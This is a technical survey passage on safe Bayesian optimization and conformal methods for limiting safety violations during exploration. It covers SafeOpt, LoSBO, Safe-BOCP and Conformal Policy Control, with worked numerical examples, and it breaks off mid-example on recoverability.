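
This function seems to have been unusually bad. Across the paper's 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each, the highest rate was the same 28.62% and the average was 3.95%. The average is a better guide to what a typical user would see. But SafeOpt's theorem limits the risk for every function that meets its assumptions, so one function with a rate of 28.62% shows that β = 2 does not provide that guarantee. The functions were all artificial and had one input, so neither figure predicts the rate on a real machine.

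### Real-β-SafeOpt and the price of a valid bound

Fiedler and colleagues' first repair, Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the rest of the algorithm and computes β from the actions taken so far:

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here B is the user's upper limit on the norm, R describes the noise as before, λ is the model's assumed noise variance, and K_t is the table of kernel values for every pair of past actions. The determinant is larger when those actions are less alike, so this term measures how much information the explorer has gathered. The older formula instead uses the most information that any actions could have provided. With B = 2, R = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, measuring ten uncorrelated actions once each gives a multiplier of 5.6, and measuring one action ten times gives 4.9. The older formula gives 5.9 in both cases if the list contains ten uncorrelated actions.

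In the table below, the true norm is 10, δ is 0.01 and each run has 20 trials. "Performance" is the height above the threshold of the algorithm's recommended action, as a percentage of the height of the best action overall.

| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
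| Computed β, norm limit 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Computed β, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Computed β, norm limit 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With the limit set to the true norm there were no violations, but in almost a third of the runs the intervals were too wide for the explorer to get started. Doubling the limit to be cautious raised that share to two thirds. With a limit of 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was below the 1% target, but the rate on the worst function was more than 13 times the target, which someone who looked only at the average would miss.

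The user therefore needs a bound on the norm that is high enough to be valid and low enough to allow exploration. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would turn ordinary engineering knowledge into such a bound. Several of them yield lower bounds, but safety requires an upper one.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data instead. At each round, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, computes the norm of each, and takes one of the largest as the limit. With more measurements, the random functions can vary less, so the limit becomes tighter. The estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions with norms between 1 and 10, well within the allowed 10%. The algorithm also tuned a real Furuta pendulum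 for 30 trials without a violation.

This replaces a guess about the norm with a guess about which distribution the function came from. The proof treats the true function's norm as another draw from the distribution that produced the simulated norms, which Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge amounts to a prior belief about the function. If the true function has a sharp drop that the simulated functions lack, the norm estimate can be too low, and measurements far from the drop won't reveal it.

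### The wrong kernel or length scale

Most kernels have a *length scale*, which sets how quickly the correlation between two actions fades with distance. If it is too long, the model is overconfident about actions that its data barely cover. For example, suppose we use the squared exponential kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1 and a single reading of 1 with noise variance 0.01. At a distance of 0.2 from that reading, a length scale of 0.2 gives a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.80, while a length scale of 0.8 gives 0.96 and 0.26. With a threshold of zero, the estimated probability of safety is 77% for the shorter length scale and 99.99% for the longer one.

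Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long and a norm limit of 10. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, although both are far above the 1% target. A length scale five times too short made the algorithm explore less effectively. Using a different kernel family with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

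The same thing has happened on real hardware. Stenger and colleagues mention an attempt to tune a controller for an autonomous racing car in which wrong settings in the Gaussian process reportedly caused safety violations. Many later projects fix these settings in advance so that a few early measurements cannot distort them, but Stenger and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear how to choose the settings for a function that nobody has measured.

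### LoSBO takes the model out of the safety check

Fiedler and colleagues' second repair is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It certifies an action x if a past reading y at some action z satisfies

y − E − L·d(z, x) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true value at z is at least y − E, and q can fall by at most L·d(z, x) on the way to x. If L and E are valid and the seed actions are safe, no violation can occur at all, so the guarantee has no δ.

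On the line from the earlier example, with L = 2 and h = 0, a reading of 0.54 at the point 0 and an error limit of 0.04 certify every point within (0.54 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.25 of 0. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified action to try next. A bad kernel can therefore waste trials but cannot lead the algorithm to try an unsafe action. For the same reason, the user may change β or the length scale during a run.

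LoSBO had no violations in the same comparison. Only 0.018% of its runs never got started, and its performance was 90.9%, higher than any version in the table. It did better partly because it could use β = 2 to choose actions without relying on that value for safety. Fiedler and colleagues haven't proved that LoSBO will find the best reachable action. They suspect it could fail to explore properly on some contrived functions, though they didn't encounter one.

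The error limit is restrictive because normally distributed noise has no maximum. LoSBO also uses each reading separately and never removes an action from the safe set. In the line example, where the points from 0.6 to 0.8 are unsafe, one faulty reading of 1.34 at 0 would make LoSBO certify every point up to 0.65 as safe, and later correct readings would not undo this.

Even with valid limits, a safe action can look unsafe. If the action's true value is just above the threshold, a downward error will push the reading below it, and the operator may stop the machine. To prevent such false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true maximum error in their experiments, which keeps the explorer far enough from the threshold.

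### Is a Lipschitz constant easier to know than a norm?

A limit on a function's norm implies a limit on its rate of change. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use this fact to avoid needing a separate Lipschitz constant. For the squared exponential kernel, the slope can be at most the norm divided by the length scale, so a norm of 10 and a length scale of 0.2 limit it to 50. A limit on the slope does not imply a limit on the norm. For example, the absolute value of x never has a slope steeper than 1, but its kink means it has no finite norm under that kernel.

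Engineers can also interpret a rate of change. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation, and say practitioners must judge case by case whether the result is reliable.

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, used LoSBO to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra, choosing the Lipschitz constants from simulations and expert knowledge. The car had to stay within two metres of its planned path and could not turn too sharply after a simulated disturbance. For the path constraint, they used a constant of 4 when tuning one setting and 10 when tuning three. The car completed 15 trials in the first experiment and 13 in the second without a violation, and the best controllers improved on their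 starting points by 70% and 28%. In simulation, a version of SafeOpt with a constant β also had no violations. The study shows that engineers can choose workable Lipschitz constants, but not that LoSBO was safer on this problem.

Others doubt that the constant is much easier to obtain than the norm. In response to LoSBO, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues say the two are about equally hard to estimate. In their 2026 paper on sampled functions, Tokmak and colleagues accept that the constant is easier to interpret but say that it is also usually unknown. They say existing estimates are either rules of thumb or have guarantees that hold only on average over possible functions. Stenger and colleagues (September 2026) also call finding an upper limit on the constant "not trivial" in practice.

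Estimating L from data is also difficult because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, an explorer must take actions to collect the data, and those actions must already be safe. Using an existing data set avoids this problem. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method that draws many batches of pairs from such a data set and records the steepest slope in each batch. The method then fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as the estimate. But the data set may lack the steepest slopes if operators have always avoided the dangerous region.

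This matters for controllers. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from the target by a factor a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks to almost nothing with a = 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold with a = 1.0001. A constant estimated from stable settings would be far too low at the edge of stability, where exploration most depends on it.

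The Lipschitz constant is still the better of the two to rely on, because it assumes less and an engineer can compare it with what is known about the machine. But the comparison only helps if it covers the steep region, and unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO also needs a maximum measurement error.

### Mis-stated noise

The usual formulas for β don't allow for errors as extreme as those in network delays and some radar readings. They also use one noise limit R for every action, but on many machines the noise depends on the setting. If the true noise exceeds R, the model fits readings that are high by chance too closely, and the lower bound can exceed the true value.

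Tokmak, Schön and Baumann created an example with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the distance from zero, and the standard bounds led to violations. However, those bounds were set for a noise limit of 0.00001, while the actual noise had a scale of 0.2 at an input of 1, which is 20,000 times as large. The example shows that underestimating the noise can be dangerous, but a real engineer would rarely be so far off.

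Their repair simulates the measurement error many times at each round, uses the largest simulated value as the limit for that reading, and widens the interval to match. With their settings and one safety function, this takes 71 simulated errors in the first round and 158 in the hundredth. The algorithm stayed safe in the example where the standard bounds failed. It still needs the norm of the function and a noise model accurate enough to simulate from.

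### Drift

SafeOpt never removes an action from its safe set. This is sound for a fixed function, but if a machine wears or its load changes, an old safety certificate can become invalid while SafeOpt still uses it.

*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) tested this on a small drone by altering its attitude controller, which keeps it level, partway through the tuning. In simulation, when the controller's gains dropped to 65% of their original values, a version of SafeOpt that kept exploring crashed the drone in all 50 runs. With gains at 40%, it crashed the real drone in 2 of 10 runs.

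The proposed repair compares each result with the model's prediction. If they differ enough, it discards the old data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again. The drone did not crash with this version, but ten flights are too few to show much about its crash rate, so the simulations are the stronger evidence. The method assumes that the drone survives the first flight after a change, because the algorithm can respond only after it has that flight's result.

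Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, plan for the change instead. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, requires a limit on how much q can change per round, and subtracts it from the lower bound whenever the explorer certifies an action. It also widens old bounds as rounds pass without informative new data. Suppose the limit is 0.02 per round and the lower bound at some action is 0.5. After ten such rounds, the bound falls to 0.3. With L = 2, the certified distance shrinks from (0.5 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.24 to (0.3 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.14. The safe set can become empty, and the algorithm then stops. TVSafeOpt protects against steady wear, but a sudden fault can change q by more than the limit.

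### Wrong safety labels

Averaging over many trials reduces random errors but not a consistent one. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads three degrees low, so that every gap looks 0.3 larger than it is. A setting whose true gap is −0.1 will then appear to have a gap of 0.2. While the standard deviation of this estimate is 0.15, the 99% lower bound is −0.15 and the explorer correctly avoids the setting. Further trials at neighbouring settings reduce the standard deviation to 0.06 without correcting the thermometer's error. The lower bound rises to 0.06, and the explorer takes the unsafe action.

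LoSBO can handle a biased thermometer if the error limit E covers both bias and random error, because LoSBO's proof doesn't assume that errors average to zero. For SafeOpt, the engineer can check the thermometer against a reference and subtract the largest plausible bias from every lower bound. Occasional gross errors are harder to guard against. In the car experiment by Menn and colleagues, a fault in the communication software sent false readings to the optimiser. No violation followed, but the proof would not have applied if a false reading had fallen outside the error limit.

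When people or programs label outcomes as safe or unsafe, missed violations lower the measured violation rate and false alarms raise it. If 1% of outcomes are violations and the labeller misses a fifth of them, the measured rate falls to 0.8%. If the same labeller also flags 1% of the safe outcomes, the measured rate rises to 1.8%, and more than half of the flagged cases are false alarms. A model trained on these labels learns partly from violations that never happened. An audit has to include a random sample of the outcomes labelled safe, because the missed violations are among them.

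### Too few examples of rare failures

If 0.1% of actions are unsafe, a data set of 1,000 randomly chosen actions will contain one unsafe action on average, but 37% of such data sets will contain none. A classifier trained on one of those has no examples of the unsafe actions it is supposed to predict.

A clean record still gives an upper confidence limit on the true violation rate p. The chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

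| Independent trials without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. A plan that allows for one violation needs about 4,740. If the labeller misses a fifth of violations, the number of clean trials needed rises from 3,000 to 3,750. The run of 100 actions with δ = 0.05 from the first section required a risk of at most 0.0005 per action, which would take about 6,000 clean trials to confirm directly. Few engineers could run that many trials on a real machine, which is why safe exploration relies heavily on assumptions about the function.

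The trials also have to be independent. LoSBO had no violations in 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions. For a claim about a new function of the same kind, the sample size is 100 functions, not a million runs, so violations could still appear in the same test on up to about 3% of such functions.

A continuous measurement can reduce the number of trials needed, because it shows how close even a safe run came to the limit. Suppose the average measurement is three standard deviations on the safe side of the limit. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, 0.13% of runs will be unsafe. If they follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, about 0.6% will be. Thirty runs would rarely be enough to tell the two distributions apart, so the reduction in trials depends on an assumption about the tail.

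### Selection by the explorer

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test actions resemble the ones the explorer will take. Suppose a screen passes 950 of 1,000 typical actions, and one of the 950 is unsafe. The violation rate among the passed actions is about 0.1%. If the explorer picked 20 of them at random, it would have only a 2% chance of including the unsafe one. But an explorer designed to gather information picks the 20 actions about which the model is most uncertain. If the unsafe action is among those 20, the violation rate among them is 5%, almost 50 times the tested rate, even though the screen has not changed.

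An explorer is quite likely to choose an unsafe action that the model has wrongly judged safe. A model makes its worst mistakes where it has little data, which is also where it is most uncertain, so an explorer that seeks uncertainty tends to choose actions the model has misjudged. An explorer that seeks high performance has a similar problem, because the action with the best estimate is often one that the model has overestimated.

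The safety test itself can have the same effect when most candidates are unsafe. For example, a reactor might have 1,000 candidate settings that would each overheat it by one degree and 100 safe settings, half of which pass the test. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test requires a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, each unsafe setting has only a 0.6% chance of passing. About six unsafe settings will pass along with 50 safe ones, so about 10% of the approved settings are unsafe.

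Bounds that hold for every action at once, such as those in SafeOpt's theorem, avoid the problem because they hold for whichever actions the explorer picks. A model whose probabilities are exactly right given the data also avoids it, because those probabilities already account for the data that led to the choice. The danger is greatest for a safety screen whose accuracy has been checked only on average.

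One remedy is to reweight the test cases so that they resemble the explorer's choices. Another is to measure the violation rate on the chosen actions themselves, but this takes many trials. If all 20 chosen actions are safe, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is still 14%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would again take about 3,000 trials without a violation. The explorer's choices also change as the model learns, so early trials may not represent later ones.

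## Can violations be limited without trusting the model?

SafeOpt and its repaired versions keep trials safe only if the engineer knows something about the safety function, such as its norm or its steepest slope. Conformal methods don't need this knowledge, because they set a threshold by counting a safety estimate's errors on calibration data. A poor estimate therefore leads to fewer approved actions rather than more violations, but the engineer has to accept a violation rate above zero. The calibration data must also resemble the cases in which the threshold will be used, and this condition fails when an explorer picks its own actions.

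### Conformal risk control

Suppose a plant uses a safety estimate to score proposed reactor settings from 0 to 1, and approves any setting that scores above a cut-off c. The engineer has 99 past proposals not used to fit the estimate, and a detailed simulation has shown which of them would overheat the reactor. For each proposal, the *loss* at cut-off c is 1 if it is unsafe but scores above c, and 0 otherwise.

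Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the lowest cut-off for which

(L₁(c) + … + Lₙ(c) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(c) is the loss on case i, n is the number of cases and B is the largest possible loss. With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the losses can add up to at most 4, so the engineer lowers the cut-off until a fifth unsafe setting would pass. With only 18 cases, even a perfect record gives 1/19, which is above 5%, so this target needs at least 19 cases. A target of 1% needs 99, and a target of 0.1% needs 999. If there are too few, the procedure falls back on the most cautious cut-off, which here approves nothing.

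The rule guarantees that the expected loss on the next proposal is at most α. If the loss is 1 when the proposal is unsafe and the screen approves it, and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of that event. The guarantee is then a chance constraint, and setting α to 5% keeps the probability at or below 5%. With a graded loss, the same rule limits average harm.

If the engineer also knew the loss on the next proposal, the lowest cut-off at which all 100 losses average at most 5% would meet the target, because the next proposal is equally likely to be any of the 100. (This requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable.) The engineer doesn't know the hundredth loss, so the rule assumes its worst value, B. This assumption can only raise the cut-off, and a higher cut-off can only turn losses of 1 into losses of 0, so the rule still meets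 the target. The argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of the safety estimate, but the estimate must stay fixed during calibration, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out. That paper also describes a construction that improves on any valid rule of this kind.

The 5% limit applies to unsafe approvals as a share of all proposals, and the unsafe share of approved proposals can be much higher. If the screen approves one proposal in ten, and 4% of all proposals are both approved and unsafe, then 40% of the approved settings are unsafe. An engineer would often prefer to limit the unsafe share of approved settings, but that share can rise with the cut-off, because a stricter screen may also reject safe settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when losses can rise in this way, their rule can fail almost completely, with an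 expected loss arbitrarily close to B.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the risk from such losses can still be controlled if the chosen cut-off is stable, meaning that adding or removing one case barely changes the risk. For a finite list of cut-offs, one of which is always safe, the paper explicitly bounds how far the risk can exceed α. With 101 cut-offs this excess is at most 7.5 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 0.8 points for 100,000. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise requires a calibration set that is large relative to the number of cut-offs.

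The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes. If no two scores tie and unsafe proposals are common enough for the cut-off to matter, about 44% of engineers who follow the rule with 99 cases will get a true rate above 5%, and about 9% will get one above 8%. To be 95% confident that a particular cut-off keeps the true rate at or below 5%, an engineer can allow only one violation among the 99 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar spread when they calibrated a program that outlines polyps in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of a polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

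### Why exploration breaks the guarantee

The 99 past proposals are informative about the next one only if it comes from the same source. An explorer that seeks high yield or high uncertainty proposes different settings than operators did, and we saw in the previous section how much this selection can raise the violation rate. The explorer's choices also depend on earlier results, possibly including the calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *feedback covariate shift*. The relation between actions and outcomes stays the same, but the mix of actions changes in response to the data.

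An explorer can deal with the shift by becoming more cautious when it sees too many violations, or it can correct for the shift in advance. Prinster and colleagues point out that an explorer knows how likely it was to choose an action before and how likely it is to choose it now, even though it doesn't know what effect the action will have.

### Adjusting the margin after each outcome

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, take the first approach. Their algorithm, Safe-BOCP, keeps SafeOpt's Gaussian process and certifies an action if its lower bound μ − βσ clears the threshold. But where SafeOpt fixes its multipliers by a formula that relies on the norm, Safe-BOCP resets β after every trial according to a running score E:

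E_{t+1} = E_t + η(v_t − a)

Here v_t is 1 if trial t was a violation and 0 if it was safe, η sets the size of the adjustments, and a is a target rate slightly below α. The next β is chosen so that a normal variable falls within β standard deviations of its mean with probability equal to the score E. A score of 0.95 gives β = 1.96, and a score of 0 or less gives β = 0. At a score of 1 or more, β is infinite and the explorer can take only the seed actions.

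In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues allowed violations in 30% of 50 trials and set η to 2. If the score starts at 0, a is 0.276. A violation then adds 1.45 to the score, and a safe trial subtracts 0.55.

| Latest trial | Score E | Next β |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| Violation | 1.45 | Infinite (seed actions only) |
| Safe | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| Safe | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Safe | −0.20 | 0 |

A violation can happen only while the score is below 1, so the score never exceeds 1 + 1.45 = 2.45. Summing the updates shows that the number of violations equals 50a plus half the final score. This is at most 13.78 + 1.22 = 15, or 30% of 50. The bound holds for any safety function and kernel, as long as the seed actions are safe and the explorer detects every violation.

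This is a long-run rate, one of the four promises in the first section, and the algorithm tends to commit as many violations as the rate allows. After a few safe trials β returns to zero, and the explorer may then take an action that has a 50% chance of being unsafe according to its model. The engineer also cannot use the method to forbid violations altogether, because the proof requires a to be positive, which in this example means allowing more than 1.5 violations over the run. Without any assumption about q, the first step outside the seed set could always be a violation.

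When safety readings are noisy, the explorer can miss a violation. A second version of the algorithm therefore counts a trial as safe only if the reading clears the threshold by a margin. For 25 trials, normally distributed noise and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The guarantee then becomes that the violation rate stays within α with probability at least 1 − δ. (For this algorithm, δ is the probability that a run exceeds its allowed rate. For SafeOpt, it was the probability of any violation at all.)

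Zhang and colleagues compared Safe-BOCP with SafeOpt on simulated functions. With the right kernel and a valid norm limit, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 trials and reached about 83% of the best possible value. Safe-BOCP reached 84.5% with an allowed violation rate of 10%, or two unsafe trials. With the wrong kernel, only SafeOpt exceeded the 10% limit. Safe-BOCP also kept to its limits when recommending films, where a rating below 4 counted as a violation, whereas SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations with a guessed norm limit of 3. Safe-BOCP is therefore useful when the model may be wrong and a violation does little harm. If the model is sound, SafeOpt gives a much stronger guarantee and performs almost as well.

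### When nobody sees the outcome that defines safety

Safe-BOCP needs feedback after each trial on whether a violation occurred. This is impossible in some medical trials, where a new treatment is acceptable only if it does no worse than standard care, within some tolerance. The doctor sees how a patient responds to the new treatment but not how the same patient would have responded to standard care. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* makes up for this missing information with offline data, the records of earlier patients.

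The method fits a predictor of outcomes under standard care to some of the records, and uses the rest as calibration data to find how far the true outcomes exceed the predictions. Suppose the predictor estimates that the standard drug would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and calibration gives an allowance of 6 points at the 99% level. With probability 99%, the standard drug would have lowered the pressure by at most 16 points. If the new drug lowers it by 12 and the tolerance is 5, the estimated safety value is 12 − 16 + 5 = 1, and the trial counts as safe. With a tolerance of 3, the value is −1 and the trial counts as a violation, although the standard drug might have lowered the pressure by only 10. The explorer passes these results to Safe-BOCP's running score.

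The upper limit is too low with probability ε, here 1%, and the explorer may then miss a real violation. To compensate, the method lowers the target rate from α to (α − ε)/(1 − ε), which is 0.0404 for α = 0.05. This formula assumes that the misses are independent of the violations the explorer detects. Subtracting ε from α avoids that assumption and gives an only slightly lower target, 0.04. The target falls quickly when safety depends on several unseen outcomes, since four of them at 1% each would reduce it to about 1%.

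If the earlier patients differ from the new ones, the method gives more weight to records that resemble the new patients. In tests on film ratings and a simulated chemical reaction, with α = 0.1 and ten random seeds each, the violation rate stayed below 10%. The upper limits were cautious, so most of the violations the algorithm counted were not real. With a tight tolerance, the explorer often went back to standard care. The limits stopped being reliable when the weights were wrong, which is a serious weakness if hospitals differ in ways the records don't show.

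According to the paper's theorem, the action at each step is safe with probability at least 1 − α. But the proof relies on Zhang and colleagues' result, which limits only the share of violations over a whole run. The offline data let the explorer check a constraint it could not otherwise check, but they don't turn this long-run limit into a limit for each patient.

### Staying close to a policy that is already safe

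Both of these methods need violations to happen before they become more cautious. Conformal Policy Control sets its limit before the explorer acts. It applies to explorers that choose at random according to a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is such a policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. The method starts from a safe policy, whose violation rate is already at most α, and a new policy that someone has optimised for performance without knowing whether it is safe. It then mixes them by *clipping*:

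p(action) ∝ min(new(action), β × safe(action))

The explorer computes this for every action and rescales the results so they add up to 1. This β is unrelated to SafeOpt's multiplier β. A large β here gives the explorer more freedom to follow the new policy, whereas in SafeOpt it makes the explorer more cautious.

Suppose there are three actions. The safe policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The records contain 200 actions that the safe policy took: 140 of A with no violations, 50 of B with 5 violations, and 10 of C with 5 violations. The safe policy's violation rate was 5%, and the engineer will tolerate 10%.

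To estimate the rate for a clipped policy, the explorer *reweights* the records. At β = 0.5, the clipped values are 0.10, 0.125 and 0.025. Dividing them by their sum, 0.25, gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The clipped policy chooses B and C twice as often as the safe policy did, so each record of B or C counts double, while each record of A counts 0.57 times. The ten violations then weigh 20 out of a total of 200, or 10%. As in conformal risk control, the explorer also counts the next action as a violation, with the largest weight any action could have, which is 2. This raises the estimate to 22/202, or 10.9%, so β = 0.5 fails.

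| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Reweighted violation rate | With the next action added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 or less (safe policy) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 16.0% | 17.6% |
| 12 or more (new policy) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 33.0% | 36.8% |

The explorer tries the values of β in order, from cautious to aggressive, and keeps the last one before the first failure, which here is 0.4. The order matters because the estimates come from limited data. At some high β the estimate might fall below 10% by luck, and an explorer that took the largest passing value would choose that β.

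A language model has too many possible outputs to list them all and rescale their probabilities, so Prinster and colleagues use *rejection sampling* instead. The explorer draws a candidate action from the safe policy and accepts it with probability new/(β × safe), or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise it discards the candidate without carrying it out and draws again. At β = 0.4 it accepts A 36% of the time and always accepts B and C, so it accepts 55% of its draws overall. It could also draw from the new policy and accept with probability β × safe/new, but then it would accept only 22%. Drawing from the new policy becomes more efficient when β is large. Either way, the accepted actions follow the clipped policy exactly. An engineer who wants a different α can recalibrate β without retraining anything.

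### What the theorem promises

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

In this formula, ε is the expected relative change in the chosen β when one case in the data replaces another. Suppose 4% of replacements move β from 0.4 to 0.5, a change of 25%, and the rest leave it unchanged. Then ε is 0.01, and with α = 0.1 and B = 1 the limit is 10.9%. If 40% of replacements moved β this much, the limit would be 19%. The guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than the target if the choice of β is stable, and much weaker if it depends on a few records. An engineer who needs a limit of 10% has to estimate ε and set α below 0.1.

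Such a result also requires the risk to change smoothly with β. Clipping ensures this, because doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any action. The engineer can check this property from the policies alone, whereas SafeOpt needs a smoothness limit on the unknown safety function. The remaining assumptions are that the safe policy is safe at level α, that the losses are bounded, that the distribution of situations the explorer meets stays the same, and that every action possible under one policy is possible under the others.

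The theorem also assumes exact weights, which nobody can compute for a run of realistic length. After several rounds, the records come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier results. The exact weight of a record is a sum over every order in which the actions could have occurred, and 20 past actions plus the next one have about 5 × 10¹⁹ orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all the past actions as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies, which makes each weight a simple ratio. This ratio is exact in the first round, when all the records come from the safe policy, but in later rounds it ignores how each policy depended on earlier data. Prinster and colleagues also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of actions, which can miss a rare action with a larger weight. The evidence that the method works over many rounds is therefore mainly experimental.

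### How it performed

The first experiment tests the cautious-to-aggressive search without a policy to control. Prinster and colleagues took the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, which had been split into separate claims, and removed the claims whose confidence score fell below a cut-off. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share can rise as the cut-off becomes stricter, because removing a true claim from an answer with two true claims and one false one raises the false share from a third to a half. Over 25 random splits of the data, the search kept the average false share within every target tested. It retained at least as many true claims as two more conservative methods, and often many more.

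The second experiment was in active learning, where a model chooses which data to learn from. The explorer picked records from three data sets, on robot arm movements, aerofoil noise and healthcare use, and preferred records its Gaussian process was uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues labelled records with unusual combinations of features as likely to be infeasible, so seeking uncertainty led the explorer towards violations. With α = 0.2, Conformal Policy Control kept the violation rate at the target while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without control.

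The third task resembled designing biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial scoring function determined whether each was feasible and how good it was. The safe policy was trained on sequences descended from a single feasible one, and the model was then repeatedly retrained on its own results. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control kept the share near the chosen limit, and the sequences still improved. At limits above 60%, the model did slightly better with control than without it, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

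They also added the method to a constrained Bayesian optimiser on a two-dimensional test function, with a limit of 40%. On its own, the optimiser exceeded the limit at all three settings of its randomness. With the method, it stayed well below it and found values that were about as good or better.

These results show that the method can keep an explorer's violations to a chosen rate without tuning. But the violations were infeasible sequences and artificial labels, and the limits were loose. A limit of 60% makes sense for saving laboratory time but not for preventing injuries. Stricter limits need many more records, especially if the new policy is very different from the safe one. For example, if there are n records with an average weight of 1, and the largest possible weight is 20, the assumed violation on the next action contributes 20/(n + 20) to the estimate. A limit of 1% therefore needs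 at least 1,980 records, even if none of them is a violation.

### Cases that the average hides

Prinster and colleagues say their guarantee is useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about whether one action is safe in one situation. For example, if nine of 99 calibration cases involve an unusual feedstock, all four permitted violations could occur in those nine, a violation rate of 44% for that group.

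The engineer can calibrate each group separately, but each group needs enough cases. The unusual feedstock has only nine, which is too few for a 5% target, so the screen would have to reject every proposal for it. Ten groups would need at least 190 cases in total, or 990 if each group is allowed four violations. Groups can also overlap, as in an application by Angelopoulos, who corrects predictions of reoffending across combinations of race and sex. Separate calibration helps only with groups that someone has defined.

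Clipping gives some protection even to groups that nobody has defined. In any situation, the clipped policy chooses an action at most β/s times as often as the safe policy does, where s is the sum of the clipped values before rescaling. In the example with three actions, this factor is 0.4/0.22, or about 1.8. If the safe policy has a violation rate of 5% in some situation, the clipped policy's rate there is at most 9.1%. The factor equals one divided by the share of the safe policy's draws that rejection sampling accepts, so an engineer can estimate it separately for each situation. Where the acceptance rate is low, the risk may be much higher than the average. The protection also depends on the safe policy's own violation rate in that situation, because a policy that is safe on average may do badly in a few rare cases.

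## What changes when one action limits the next?

An engineer can shut down the reactor after each trial and start the next one with any settings, but a planetary rover has to start each move where the last one ended. A move that does no damage can still leave the rover in a crater it can't get out of. The explorer therefore has to check both that an action is safe and that it leaves a safe way to continue.

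### Recoverability on a small grid

The *state* of a system is everything about its present situation that affects what can happen next, such as a rover's position or a pendulum's angle and speed. A state is *recoverable* if some policy leads from it back to a known safe state without a violation. If the system's behavior isn't fully known, the explorer can only estimate the probability that a state is recoverable.

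Suppose a robot stands on one of six squares of ground with these heights:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | 3 (start) | 1 | 2 |
| Lower row | unknown | 4 | 3 |

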